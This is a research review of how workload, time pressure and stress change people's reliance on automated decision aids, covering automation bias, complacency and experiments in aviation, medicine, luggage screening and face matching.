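# Stress, time pressure and workload as causes of greater reliance on automated advice

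## What counts as relying on automated advice, and four pressures that change it

An automated decision aid gives a person a recommendation, a classification or an alert and leaves the final decision to that person. Pilots, radar operators, doctors and bank staff all use such aids. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with equipment, have spent decades studying two problems. People follow a machine into an error they could have caught, or they ignore a machine that is right. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on why people use or reject machines, gives cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A narrower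 question is how people's use of automated advice changes when they are busy, hurried or frightened.

On a quiet morning, a program recommends that a reviewer at a payments company block a customer's large transfer. She opens the account history, finds that the customer is buying a house, and releases the money. Some weeks later, criminals break into the company's systems. Four hundred transfers are waiting, she has about fifteen seconds for each, her manager has told the team that the company may not survive the night, and her heart is pounding. The program recommends that she block another transfer for a house purchase, and she blocks it without opening the account history.

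Her use of the program has clearly changed, but it is less clear which of three different things happened: she relied on it more, trusted it more, or grew complacent about it.

Reliance is how often, or how far, a person's final decision follows automated advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when the person could have known it was wrong. Verification, or cross-checking, means testing the advice against independent information before acting on it, as the reviewer did on Tuesday when she opened the account.

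Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They borrow from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. A shortage of time can therefore reduce reliance as well as increase it, depending on whether using the machine saves time or takes more. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also think little of a system and have to rely on it anyway. The reviewer in her crisis hour may be in that position. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, divide the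 available measures in the same way, with questionnaires and bodily signals for trust and observed behaviour for its results. Steady questionnaire scores through a crisis therefore don't establish that people's reliance was steady too.

### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

The term "automation bias" comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied it together in the 1990s, largely with aviation in mind. It means using what a machine reports as a substitute for seeking out and weighing information oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of that work, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors.

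Both errors occurred in her laboratory's simulated flying task, in which students steered with a joystick and watched several gauges while an automated aid announced when a gauge had moved into its red zone. In an omission error, a gauge went into the red without an announcement and the student did nothing. In a commission error, the aid announced a red gauge and the student pressed the button even though the gauge read normal. Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of its six false directives, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate.

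Skitka distinguishes two ways that commission errors can happen. A person may never look at the gauge, which she calls a short-circuited analysis, or may see that the gauge disagrees with the automated advice and follow the advice anyway. The distinction matters for studying pressure because lack of time or attention would explain why someone did not look much better than it would explain why someone discounted what they saw.

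Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants, whether or not an error results. If the payments program is wrong in one case out of ten and the reviewer spot-checks one in a thousand, she is complacent even on a day when every recommendation happens to be right. Skitka uses the word more loosely, for a general slackness that people would show with or without a machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

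Policy writing on AI tends to define automation bias more broadly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition is convenient, but it merges a cause with its result. Someone who checks every source and misreads one has over-relied without substituting the machine for their own search. This report keeps the older, narrower meaning because it leaves open the question of why a person followed bad advice.

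In research on alarms, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* further distinguishes "compliance", acting when an alert sounds, from "reliance", staying passive as long as none does. An earlier paper, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had put this forward as "a possible distinction" between two dimensions of users' trust. A smoke detector that goes off whenever somebody makes toast gives the household good reason to stop complying, but no reason to doubt its silence. One that never goes off falsely but misses half of all fires deserves instant compliance, though its silence is only weak evidence that there is no fire. Studies of AI recommendations mostly ignore this distinction and use "reliance" for following the advice. Here the word covers both responses.

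### Workload, time pressure, threat and acute stress

Outside a laboratory, the four pressures usually occur together, as they did in the reviewer's crisis hour, but each can also occur alone.

Workload is how much of a person's attention the current tasks take up. A clerk who answers the phone, sorts the post and checks a program's address corrections in one morning has a high workload, even if he is calm, has no deadline, and a wrong address would cost the office only a stamp. An automated aid does not necessarily reduce workload; Skitka's students rated their task as equally difficult with and without one.

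Time pressure means having less time for a decision than one would otherwise take. For example, a quiz player might have ten seconds to accept or reject an answer that an app suggests. His workload is low because he has only one question to consider, and only the round is at stake.

Threat is the prospect of serious harm to oneself, one's group or one's organization. A woman who lives beside a river learns that it may flood in three days, and an app advises her to leave. She is frightened, but she has little else to do and enough time to read the forecast, ring the river authority and ask her neighbours what they did last time.

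Acute stress is the short-term bodily and mental response to a demand or a danger, and researchers detect it through cortisol, heart rate or reported anxiety. Threat often causes stress, but either can occur without the other, although people tend to use the two words interchangeably. A volunteer who holds a hand in ice water for a couple of minutes shows a stress response without facing serious harm. When a company board hears that the firm may fail within the year, its members face a threat but may well discuss it without their heart rates rising.

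These distinctions matter because the four pressures would change reliance in different ways. The clerk could check the program's corrections if he put the phone down, so checking would take attention he is using on the phone. The quiz player could not check the app's answer however hard he concentrated. The woman by the river has time and attention to spare, so if she follows the app more or less readily than she would on an ordinary weekend, fear itself is the likely cause. An experiment that doubles the number of decisions per minute raises both workload and time pressure, so it cannot separate their effects. Adding a second task without changing the deadline comes closer to isolating workload.

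### How researchers measure reliance

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can count it, but different counts measure different things. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, participants answered alone, saw the advice and then answered again. This design lets researchers calculate the switch fraction, the share of decisions in which a person changes the first answer after seeing the advice. If the person first disagreed with the machine and then switched to its answer, the advice very probably caused the change. The agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice, is simpler because it needs no first answer, but it also includes decisions that would have matched without the advice. Neither fraction measures whether following the advice was right.

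Thirteen of the 22 studies measure over-reliance as how often people accept wrong advice. This counts someone as over-reliant even if their first answer was already the same wrong answer and the advice changed nothing. A remedy from Schemmer and colleagues, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of the studies, is to look only at cases where either the person or the machine was right at the start, but not both. It measures how often people switch to the machine's answer when they began wrong and the machine was right, and how often they keep their own when they began right and the machine was wrong.

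Another approach is to count how many times a person opens the account, reads a second instrument or goes back to the original document before deciding. This is the most direct measure of verification, and it can fall sharply even while every decision is correct. It only works where checking leaves a record. Skitka's students had the gauges and the aid's announcements on one screen, so there was no record of when they glanced at a gauge.

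For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a rescue coordinator guesses that 40 people are inside a collapsed building, a program estimates 60, and the coordinator settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, because the coordinator moved halfway to the program's estimate. Ignoring the program would give 0 and adopting its figure would give 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and negative when a person moves away from the advice. It does not measure accuracy. Moving to 50 cuts the coordinator's error from 20 to 10 if 60 people are inside, but raises it from 0 to 10 if there are 40.

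Most of these measures need the person's answer before they see the advice, which makes emergencies awkward to study. Outside the laboratory, nobody records what the reviewer thinks about a transfer before the program's recommendation appears. An experiment that makes her write it down also makes her think about the case for a moment, which a real crisis might not. Another caution is that 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices.

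### When relying more is sensible

Suppose the payments program is right in 80 cases out of 100 at any hour. Working without it, the reviewer is right in 90 when she has time to open accounts, but in 60 during the crisis hour, when she judges from a single line on the screen. Suppose too that the answer is always "block" or "release", and that her mistakes are independent of the program's.

| Out of 100 cases | Calm hour | Crisis hour |
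|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and program disagree | 26 | 44 |
| Reviewer right in those cases | 18 | 12 |
| Program right in those cases | 8 | 32 |
| Correct decisions if she always keeps her own answer | 90 | 60 |
| Correct decisions if she always follows the program | 80 | 80 |

When she and the program disagree, she does better to keep her own judgement in the calm hour and to switch to the program's every time in the crisis hour. Her switch fraction rises from 0 to 44 per cent, which is sensible because her own judgement has got worse and the program's has not.

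She also accepts more wrong recommendations, 20 in 100 cases instead of 2. In 8 of the 20, her own first answer was wrong too. In the other 12 she had been right, but nothing on her screen distinguished those cases from the 32 in which the program corrected her. If she had no time to look further, she could not have known which recommendations were wrong, so none of the 20 is over-reliance as defined above. An experimenter who counted only accepted wrong recommendations would still report a tenfold rise in over-reliance.

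Suppose instead that the payee's name is one click away, and that money for a house nearly always goes to a law firm. The check takes three seconds and she has fifteen. Blocking the house payment without opening it is then over-reliance, even though following the program blindly is still better than guessing. To judge a person's conduct in an emergency, we need to know which checks they had time to make. Experiments differ a good deal in whether they allow any such check.

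The same people can also rely sensibly on an aid and over-rely on it within the same hour. Skitka's students responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events with the aid and about 84 without it, so the aid helped overall. But they missed many of the events it failed to announce, even though the gauges were in plain view and always accurate.

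## Workload: why busy people check automated output less

Skitka's students missed those events while they were steering. They had to follow a moving target constantly with the joystick, which took more of their attention than anything else on the screen. A gauge that went into the red returned to normal by itself after ten seconds. To catch one that the aid had not announced, a student had to repeatedly look away from the target to read the gauges, and nearly always found nothing wrong.

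Human-factors researchers explain the effect of workload mainly through attention. Checking takes attention, which is limited, and several tasks may need it in the same few seconds. Neglecting most tasks has a visible effect. For example, when a student lets go of the joystick, the target slides off centre. But when people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, they see no effect until the machine is wrong. A busy person who has to drop something will therefore tend to drop the checking, and may see no reason to resume it.

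The trade-off fits in one line. A check is worth making when

p × L > c × v

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is what the error costs if it gets through, c is how many seconds the check takes, and v is what each of those seconds is worth to the other tasks.

Suppose the clerk's address-correction program is wrong in one correction out of twenty, and each wrong address costs the office £2. Accepting a correction unchecked then costs 10p on average. A check takes five seconds. On a quiet morning, when each second he could spend on the phone or the post is worth 1p, the check costs 5p and he should make it. When the phone rings constantly and each second is worth 3p, the check costs 15p and he should accept the correction unchecked.

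Workload changes only v. If the program were wrong once in fifty times, an unchecked correction would cost 4p on average, and he would do better not to check even on the quiet morning. The same is true if checking an address means a one-minute call to the customer. Nobody does this sum at work, and people in the experiments often depart from it, but it is useful to distinguish three reasons for not checking: the person is busy, the machine is usually right, or the check is hard.

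### Several tasks against one

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the experimenters measured how many of these the participants detected. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

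After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than participants whose routine kept switching between reliability levels. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant.

The single-task result is the best evidence that workload matters here. People who only monitored had as much reason to trust the automated routine as people who were also steering, and their job was probably duller. If trust or boredom were enough to make someone stop watching, the people who only monitored should have stopped too. The deadlines were the same in both conditions, so the comparison is more relevant to workload than to time pressure.

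The effect of constant reliability is harder to explain by the clerk's reasoning, which implies that a routine that misses many malfunctions should get more checks than one that misses few. Participants with an unchanging routine did worse as a group than those whose routine alternated between good and poor, even though some of them had a routine that was poor throughout. Predictability seems to have mattered more than quality. People may stop checking a machine once they know what to expect of it, good or bad, but a machine that worked well ten minutes ago and now misses malfunctions gives them a reason to keep checking.

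Parasuraman and colleagues measured omission errors, in which participants missed a malfunction that the machine had not reported. The experiment did not test whether busy people are more likely to act on a wrong recommendation.

### One lapse of attention, two kinds of error

Seventeen years later, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey addressed that gap in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Many researchers had regarded automation bias as a decision bias, a mental shortcut like those people use to judge probabilities. Parasuraman and Manzey traced it partly to attention.

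In their model, a person has some tendency to watch a particular machine less closely than they might. This tendency depends partly on the machine, such as its reliability and consistency, and partly on the person, including their general attitude to technology. The situation affects how much the tendency changes their behaviour. Even someone who thinks highly of the machine may keep an eye on it when they have only one task, but when they have several, their attention shifts from the raw information behind the machine's output to the tasks they have to do themselves.

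If the machine's output is correct, a lapse in checking does no harm, but each uneventful hour makes another lapse more likely. If the output is wrong, the same lapse can cause either an omission error, in which the person misses something the machine failed to report, or a commission error, in which the person acts on a false report. Noticing a failure makes people more watchful again, at least for a time.

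This model is weakest on commission errors, because a person can also make one after looking at the gauge and discounting it. Skitka tested that possibility by giving 70 students the gauge readings, so they did not have to look for them. She asked the students to imagine that they were flying an airliner and heard a bang and smelled smoke. The on-board computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which gave different figures for how often the computer and the gauges were right.

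The students mostly went with whichever source was more accurate. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01. Another 69 students, who answered similar questions about a car whose computer and gauges gave conflicting information about an overheating engine, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people who had obeyed false directives in her flying task had probably not looked at the gauges, since students who had both readings in front of them showed no general preference for the computer.

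That is a reasonable inference, but the students in the stories had nothing to steer, and Skitka had told them exactly how reliable each source was, which pilots and doctors seldom know. The average for the airliner story also doesn't show that one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring but also had 75 multiplications to do. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events as the students flying alone and followed about as many false directives. If people check less because they are short of attention, a second person should help. But these co-pilots were busy too, so the result is only weak evidence against that explanation. It suggests that a second reviewer who is also busy may add very little checking.

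### Does workload act through trust?

Busy people may also follow a machine's advice because they come to think better of the machine, but Skitka's flying experiment gives this explanation only limited support. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time. Students put the figure at about 81 or 82 per cent, yet they followed most of its false directives. Students who thought the aid gave more false directives did make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). However, commission errors were more strongly correlated with feeling that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map (0.66).

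Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared workload with trust more directly in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, they tested 17 Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, an aviator simultaneously monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources. Aviators could switch on automation for any task whenever they liked, and an on-screen prompt offered it when their performance on a task fell below a set level. They rated their workload from time to time on a sliding scale, and filled in questionnaires about their trust in technology before the trials and their trust in this automation after each one.

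Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on automation when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.78 when they accepted and 15.85 when they did not. Neither questionnaire predicted whether they would accept, whether they would switch automation on unprompted, or how long they would leave it running. Over 68 trials (four for each aviator), they chose unprompted to automate resource management in 59, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need almost constant adjustment, so they interfere most with other tasks.

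With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none. The workload result also needs some care, because the experimenters did not control how busy an aviator was when a prompt appeared. Prompts came when performance was slipping, and an aviator who is struggling may both report a high workload and welcome help. Ranes and colleagues did vary the order of easy and hard stretches, which had no significant effect on the use of automation, but both orders mixed the two, so comparing them shows little about the effect of load itself. A more conservative statistical test still linked workload with accepting prompts, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.036, compared with p < 0.001 in the original analysis).

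Accepting the prompts also generally helped performance, as each additional 10 per cent of the time with automation on was associated with a gain of about one point in task score. The aviators did not feel any less busy, perhaps because they kept watching what the automation did. Ranes and colleagues did not count how often aviators checked the automation or missed its mistakes, and five-minute trials would be unlikely to reveal a lapse that took about 20 minutes to appear in Parasuraman's experiment. The Army study therefore supports the claim that busy people accept more automated help, but it doesn't test whether they check it less.

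### Errors with only one task to do

People often check automated output poorly even when they have only one task, so competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of what AI does to clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

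| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had no competing tasks, such as tracking with a joystick or managing fuel, and the evidence against a wrong suggestion was in the image they were reading. The size of the fall partly reflects the design, which compares wrong suggestions with right ones and does not show how the same people would have rated the same images without suggestions. Ten correct suggestions in a row also gave the less experienced readers some grounds for deferring to the system. Even so, it is hard to attribute the fall to other tasks taking up their attention.

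Papers on medical AI often report that wrong advice from a decision aid raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, which may at first seem to support the workload account. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the figure to a 2017 review, but it comes from an earlier review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), which pooled four health care studies.

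The 26 per cent is a relative increase. If doctors without an aid make the wrong decision in 20 cases out of 100, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. The figure also compares people who received wrong advice with people who received none, so it can't be used to tell whether busy people are affected more. Three of the four studies gave participants only one task, so if anything the figure is evidence that people follow wrong advice when they have nothing else to do.

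Goddard and colleagues named workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that influence automation bias. They also found that most research reported better overall performance with decision support. To better isolate the harm, they proposed counting cases in which someone changes a correct answer to the system's wrong one. This happened at rates of 6 to 11 per cent across several medical specialties.

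*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found automation bias in single tasks, although the prevailing view in human factors was that it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. The single-task cases typically involved making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a system, with machine output that was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera proposed that automation bias depends on the cognitive load of the decision, meaning the mental effort it takes, and that multitasking is only one source of that load.

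Whether people check automated advice depends on how much effort checking takes, as well as on how busy they are. Checking a gauge takes a glance, so a person will usually do it unless something else needs their attention. Checking a suggested rating for a mammogram means reading the mammogram, which is the whole job. A radiologist who does that every time gets a second opinion but saves no effort, so accepting the suggestion is tempting even when the department is quiet.

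This preserves the attention account but makes it harder to disprove, because almost any error fits if load can explain errors among people with one task as well as people with four. Researchers would need to change the load directly and see whether the errors change with it. Lyell and Coiera also noted that few of the studies they reviewed had tested whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group, and that researchers reported it in very different ways.

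In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested whether interruptions and task complexity increase automation bias. Participants prescribed medicines on a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes wrong. The tasks were simple, simple with interruptions, or complex. Wrong decision support led participants to miss more prescribing errors than they did with no support. They accepted false alerts in 65.8 per cent of cases in the simple tasks, 53.5 per cent in the interrupted ones and 51.7 per cent in the complex ones. Neither complexity nor interruptions had a significant effect on the bias, and the raw acceptance rate for false alerts was highest in the simple tasks, the opposite of what the workload account predicts.

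The result is hard to reconcile with the view that load explains all automation bias. The interruptions and added complexity may have been too mild to strain anyone. Checking may also have been too much trouble even in the simple tasks, since finding out whether two drugs interact means opening a reference and reading it, however few drugs the patient takes. In that case, making people busier would prevent few checks, because many participants were not checking to begin with.

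Records of whether prescribers consult drug references give some support to this second reading. In a related experiment, researchers logged whether participants opened the relevant references. Fewer did so when they had wrong decision support than when they had none, in both simple and complex tasks. People who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more omission and commission errors. The aid reduced checking even without added workload. In Parasuraman's experiment, by contrast, people with an automated monitor and no other task watched it closely, but checking it took only a glance at the same screen.

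## Time pressure: when following the aid helps and when it hides errors

A busy prescriber can still spend a minute checking a drug alert in a reference book if it worries her enough. If she has only twenty seconds to prescribe, she can't check it, and has to choose between the aid's answer and whatever she can work out in that time.

### A rule for accuracy

For accuracy alone, a person should follow the aid when it is likelier to be right than they are in the time they have. Write a for the aid's chance of being right and h(t) for the person's chance after t seconds of their own work. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the person and the aid make their mistakes independently. Then the aid is right and the person wrong in a share a × (1 − h(t)) of cases, and the person is right and the aid wrong in a share h(t) × (1 − a). When they disagree, the person should switch if

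a × (1 − h(t)) > h(t) × (1 − a)

which simplifies to a > h(t).

A deadline lowers h(t) but usually doesn't change a, because most machines answer in a fraction of a second. That is why the payments reviewer did better by following the program in her crisis hour but not in the calm one. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) gives the same condition for airport security, where time pressure could even improve results if it made screeners follow an aid more accurate than they were.

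The aid's and the person's chances of being right in a particular case can differ from their averages. A border officer who is worse than a face recognition program at comparing strangers should still overrule it when the traveller is a cousin she knows well.

### The catches that an average hides

The rule treats every mistake as equally bad, but people often pair a human with a machine to catch a few mistakes that would do great harm. Suppose 1,000 travellers pass the border officer's desk and 10 carry someone else's passport. The program wrongly flags 10 of the 990 honest travellers and recognizes 5 of the 10 impostors. Working in a hurry and without the program, the officer would wrongly suspect 99 honest travellers and recognize 6 impostors. Her mistakes are independent of the program's.

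| Out of 1,000 travellers | She uses only her own judgement | She always follows the program | She stops anyone whom she or the program suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest travellers stopped | 99 | 10 | 108 |
| Impostors let through | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 897 | 985 | 890 |

Following the program raises the officer's accuracy from 89.7 to 98.5 per cent. Judged by accuracy alone, the program seems to have made up for the time pressure. But because she always agrees with it, her results are the same as if the program had decided alone, and she misses all five impostors that it misses. On her own judgement she would have caught three of them.

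If the officer stops everyone whom either she or the program suspects, 3 fewer impostors get through than under the program alone, but 98 more honest travellers are stopped. That is a good trade if letting in one impostor is worse than wrongly stopping about 33 honest people. Otherwise, she should follow the program, and the airport might not need her.

Most experiments on time pressure measure average accuracy and include many cases where a mistake would be serious. In the luggage study by Rieger and colleagues, for example, half of the bags contained a gun or a knife. This design lets researchers collect enough data in an hour, but it also makes their results better evidence about the bottom row of the table than about the row above it.

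### Hurry with a good aid and with a poor one

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with a diagnostic aid, varying the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants with less time were more likely to depend on the aid. This extra dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when the aid was unreliable. Some of that loss would probably have happened without the aid, since hurried people also do worse alone.

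A separate experiment that Rice and Keller published the same year suggests that people with plenty of time can rely too little on an aid. Tunstall and Rice (2013) summarize its results in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. Participants who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Participants under time pressure tended to comply, and matched or beat the aid.

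Tunstall and Rice then varied both the time available and how hard the target was to find. Following the aid under time pressure helped less when the target was easy to find. The accuracy rule predicts this, because a person who can spot an easy target in a couple of seconds has little to gain from advice.

*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) reports Rice and Keller's explanation that time pressure makes people rush their processing of information and switch to a more intuitive way of deciding. McGuire and Bernkopf add that the shortage of time alone may cause the switch, without any stress.

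People who follow an aid when hurried may keep following it once they have time to judge for themselves, which suggests that a shortage of time is not the only cause. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) describes a test of this with 72 students at New Mexico State University, who looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Some were hurried in both sessions, some in neither, and some in only one. Students hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were still hurried, and they kept complying when they had time to overrule the aid, apparently because they had learned that complying worked.

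Learning to accept the recommendations of an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time is good for accuracy, but it could make people less likely to catch the aid's errors. A payments team that learns to accept a program's recommendations during a busy week may keep doing so in the quiet week after, when it would have time to check them. The students had only two sessions, so the experiment does not show how long such a habit would last.

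### Asking the machine for a plan

In these target-detection tasks, the aid gave advice unprompted. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied an aid that gave advice only on request. Their participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles on several ships to a list of strike missions. Each mission needed a particular warhead and navigation equipment. Participants also had to favour important missions, missiles with a good chance of hitting, and ships due back in port soon. They could build the plan by hand or press a button for an automatic match, which always met the warhead and navigation requirements but usually wasn't the best plan possible.

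Each participant worked through two five-minute scenarios. In the one with high time pressure, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to plan again. Among the 16 people whose data Boussemart and colleagues could analyse, the odds of calling on the automation more often were about twice as high in that scenario (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42).

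The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. They also logged mouse actions and looked for three recurring sequences, such as browsing, selecting and then creating a match. These three sequences covered about 85 per cent of what people did and were about as frequent in both scenarios, so the researchers had no clear evidence that people changed their strategy.

The doubling may not show that time pressure increased reliance. The reversed priorities gave participants a second problem as well as less time, so an extra call to the automation may only mean that they needed an extra plan. Boussemart and colleagues checked that the two scenarios produced similar numbers of calls in the first three and a half minutes. That rules out a difference in initial difficulty, but it doesn't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the new problem.

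The participants' comments afterwards partly suggest the opposite. Several realized too late that they should have used the automation after the new orders, but they had felt too pressured to think straight. Others had refused to use it at all because they didn't know how the algorithm worked and thought they could do better by hand. The participant with the best score under high time pressure trusted the algorithm, took its plan and changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. People in a rush may use an aid less if they have to remember to consult it and aren't in the habit of doing so.

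### Luggage screening: no sign of extra dependence

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) found less support for the idea that hurried people rely on automation. They gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag, with no aid, a highly reliable aid or an unreliable one. The aid's advice came before the inspection in one experiment, and between the inspection and the final decision in the other.

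When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid, but when the advice came afterwards, it harmed only the people who had no aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, although it had in Rice and Keller's study. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The difference may arise because people who look first know how much they managed to see. If 4.5 seconds was too short to search the bag, they can fall back on the advice. People who get the advice first have to decide how far to search before they know how hard the bag is to search. Designers can choose when the advice appears and how much of the aid's reasoning to display. Tatasciore and Loft examined the second choice in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*.

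Later papers disagree about what Rieger and Manzey found. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by the pair as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, but the luggage study's abstract reports no such fall. Its closest result is that time pressure did as much harm with an aid as without one when the advice came first. This is reason to doubt that people under time pressure relied on the aid more, but it doesn't show that they relied on it less.

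Rieger and Manzey's other study of time pressure, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, doesn't fit that interpretation well either. They had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image and tracked how much of it they uncovered with the mouse. Time pressure made people worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but only when they worked unaided. With a highly reliable aid, they did as well under time pressure as they did with more time. They searched less under time pressure, and they also searched less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that they followed it without checking thoroughly. Again, people with the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

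People can be expected to search less under a deadline, so less searching doesn't by itself mean more reliance on the aid. Better evidence would be that time pressure reduces searching more when people have an aid than when they don't. Rieger and colleagues tested this in the 2021 luggage study, giving 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds for each bag. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then could view it only through a small window that they moved with the mouse. In half of the trials they had an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time and erred mostly by raising false alarms.

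Participants made correct decisions about 90.4 per cent of the bags when they had 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent when they had 5 seconds. With the aid, they searched a smaller area of the bags that contained no weapon. But the researchers found no interaction between time pressure and the aid in accuracy, response time or the area searched, so hurried participants apparently relied on the aid no more than the others did.

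The aid made participants slightly less accurate. They were right about 88.3 per cent of the time without it and 86.3 per cent with it. Even the hurried group was about as accurate as the aid, so it had little to gain by switching to the aid's answers. Rieger and colleagues make this point, and add that the earlier American experiments used much stronger time pressure. Rice's participants may have had no choice but to depend on their aid.

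Time pressure did make people miss more weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points for bags with a weapon and 4.0 points for bags without one. The experimenters counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon", so some of these misses may be bags that people never finished searching. A real checkpoint also needs a rule for bags that screeners don't finish searching, and if it lets those bags through, time pressure will lead to more missed weapons.

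### Faces that disappear

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested whether hurried people accept more of a good aid's rare mistakes, which was not the main purpose of the experiments above. They recruited 129 American adults online, gave them 78 pairs of faces, and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and gave a final answer. The system was right for 92.3 per cent of the pairs, as the instructions stated.

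| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Trials in which people changed their decision | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

Hua and colleagues found that people changed their decisions significantly more often with a time limit of 2 seconds than with 10, and gained more from the system. But the researchers point out that people also had more reason to change at 2 seconds, because their first answers were worse and so disagreed with the system more often. By a rough calculation, participants gave up their own answer in a little under half of the disagreements at both time limits. Time pressure seems to have caused more disagreements without making people much more likely to give way in each one.

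By the accuracy rule, the participants should have followed the system every time, because it was right far more often than they were at every speed. They could have reached 92.3 per cent accuracy by copying it. Like Rice and Keller's participants who had time to spare, they lost accuracy by overruling good advice.

Participants switched to the system's answer more often when they were unsure of their first answer. When that answer was a guess, they switched in 30 per cent of trials if the system was right and 33 per cent if it was wrong. When they had called it definite, they switched in 6.7 per cent of trials, whether the system was right or wrong.

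On the pairs the system got wrong, its advice lowered participants' accuracy at every speed. The drop was not significantly larger under more time pressure (p = 0.29), although Hua and colleagues had predicted it would be. The experiment had little chance of detecting a difference, because the system made only two errors at each speed. This left 258 decisions to analyse at each speed, out of 3,354. The problem is hard to avoid in studies of highly reliable systems, because adding enough errors for a good test would make the system less reliable.

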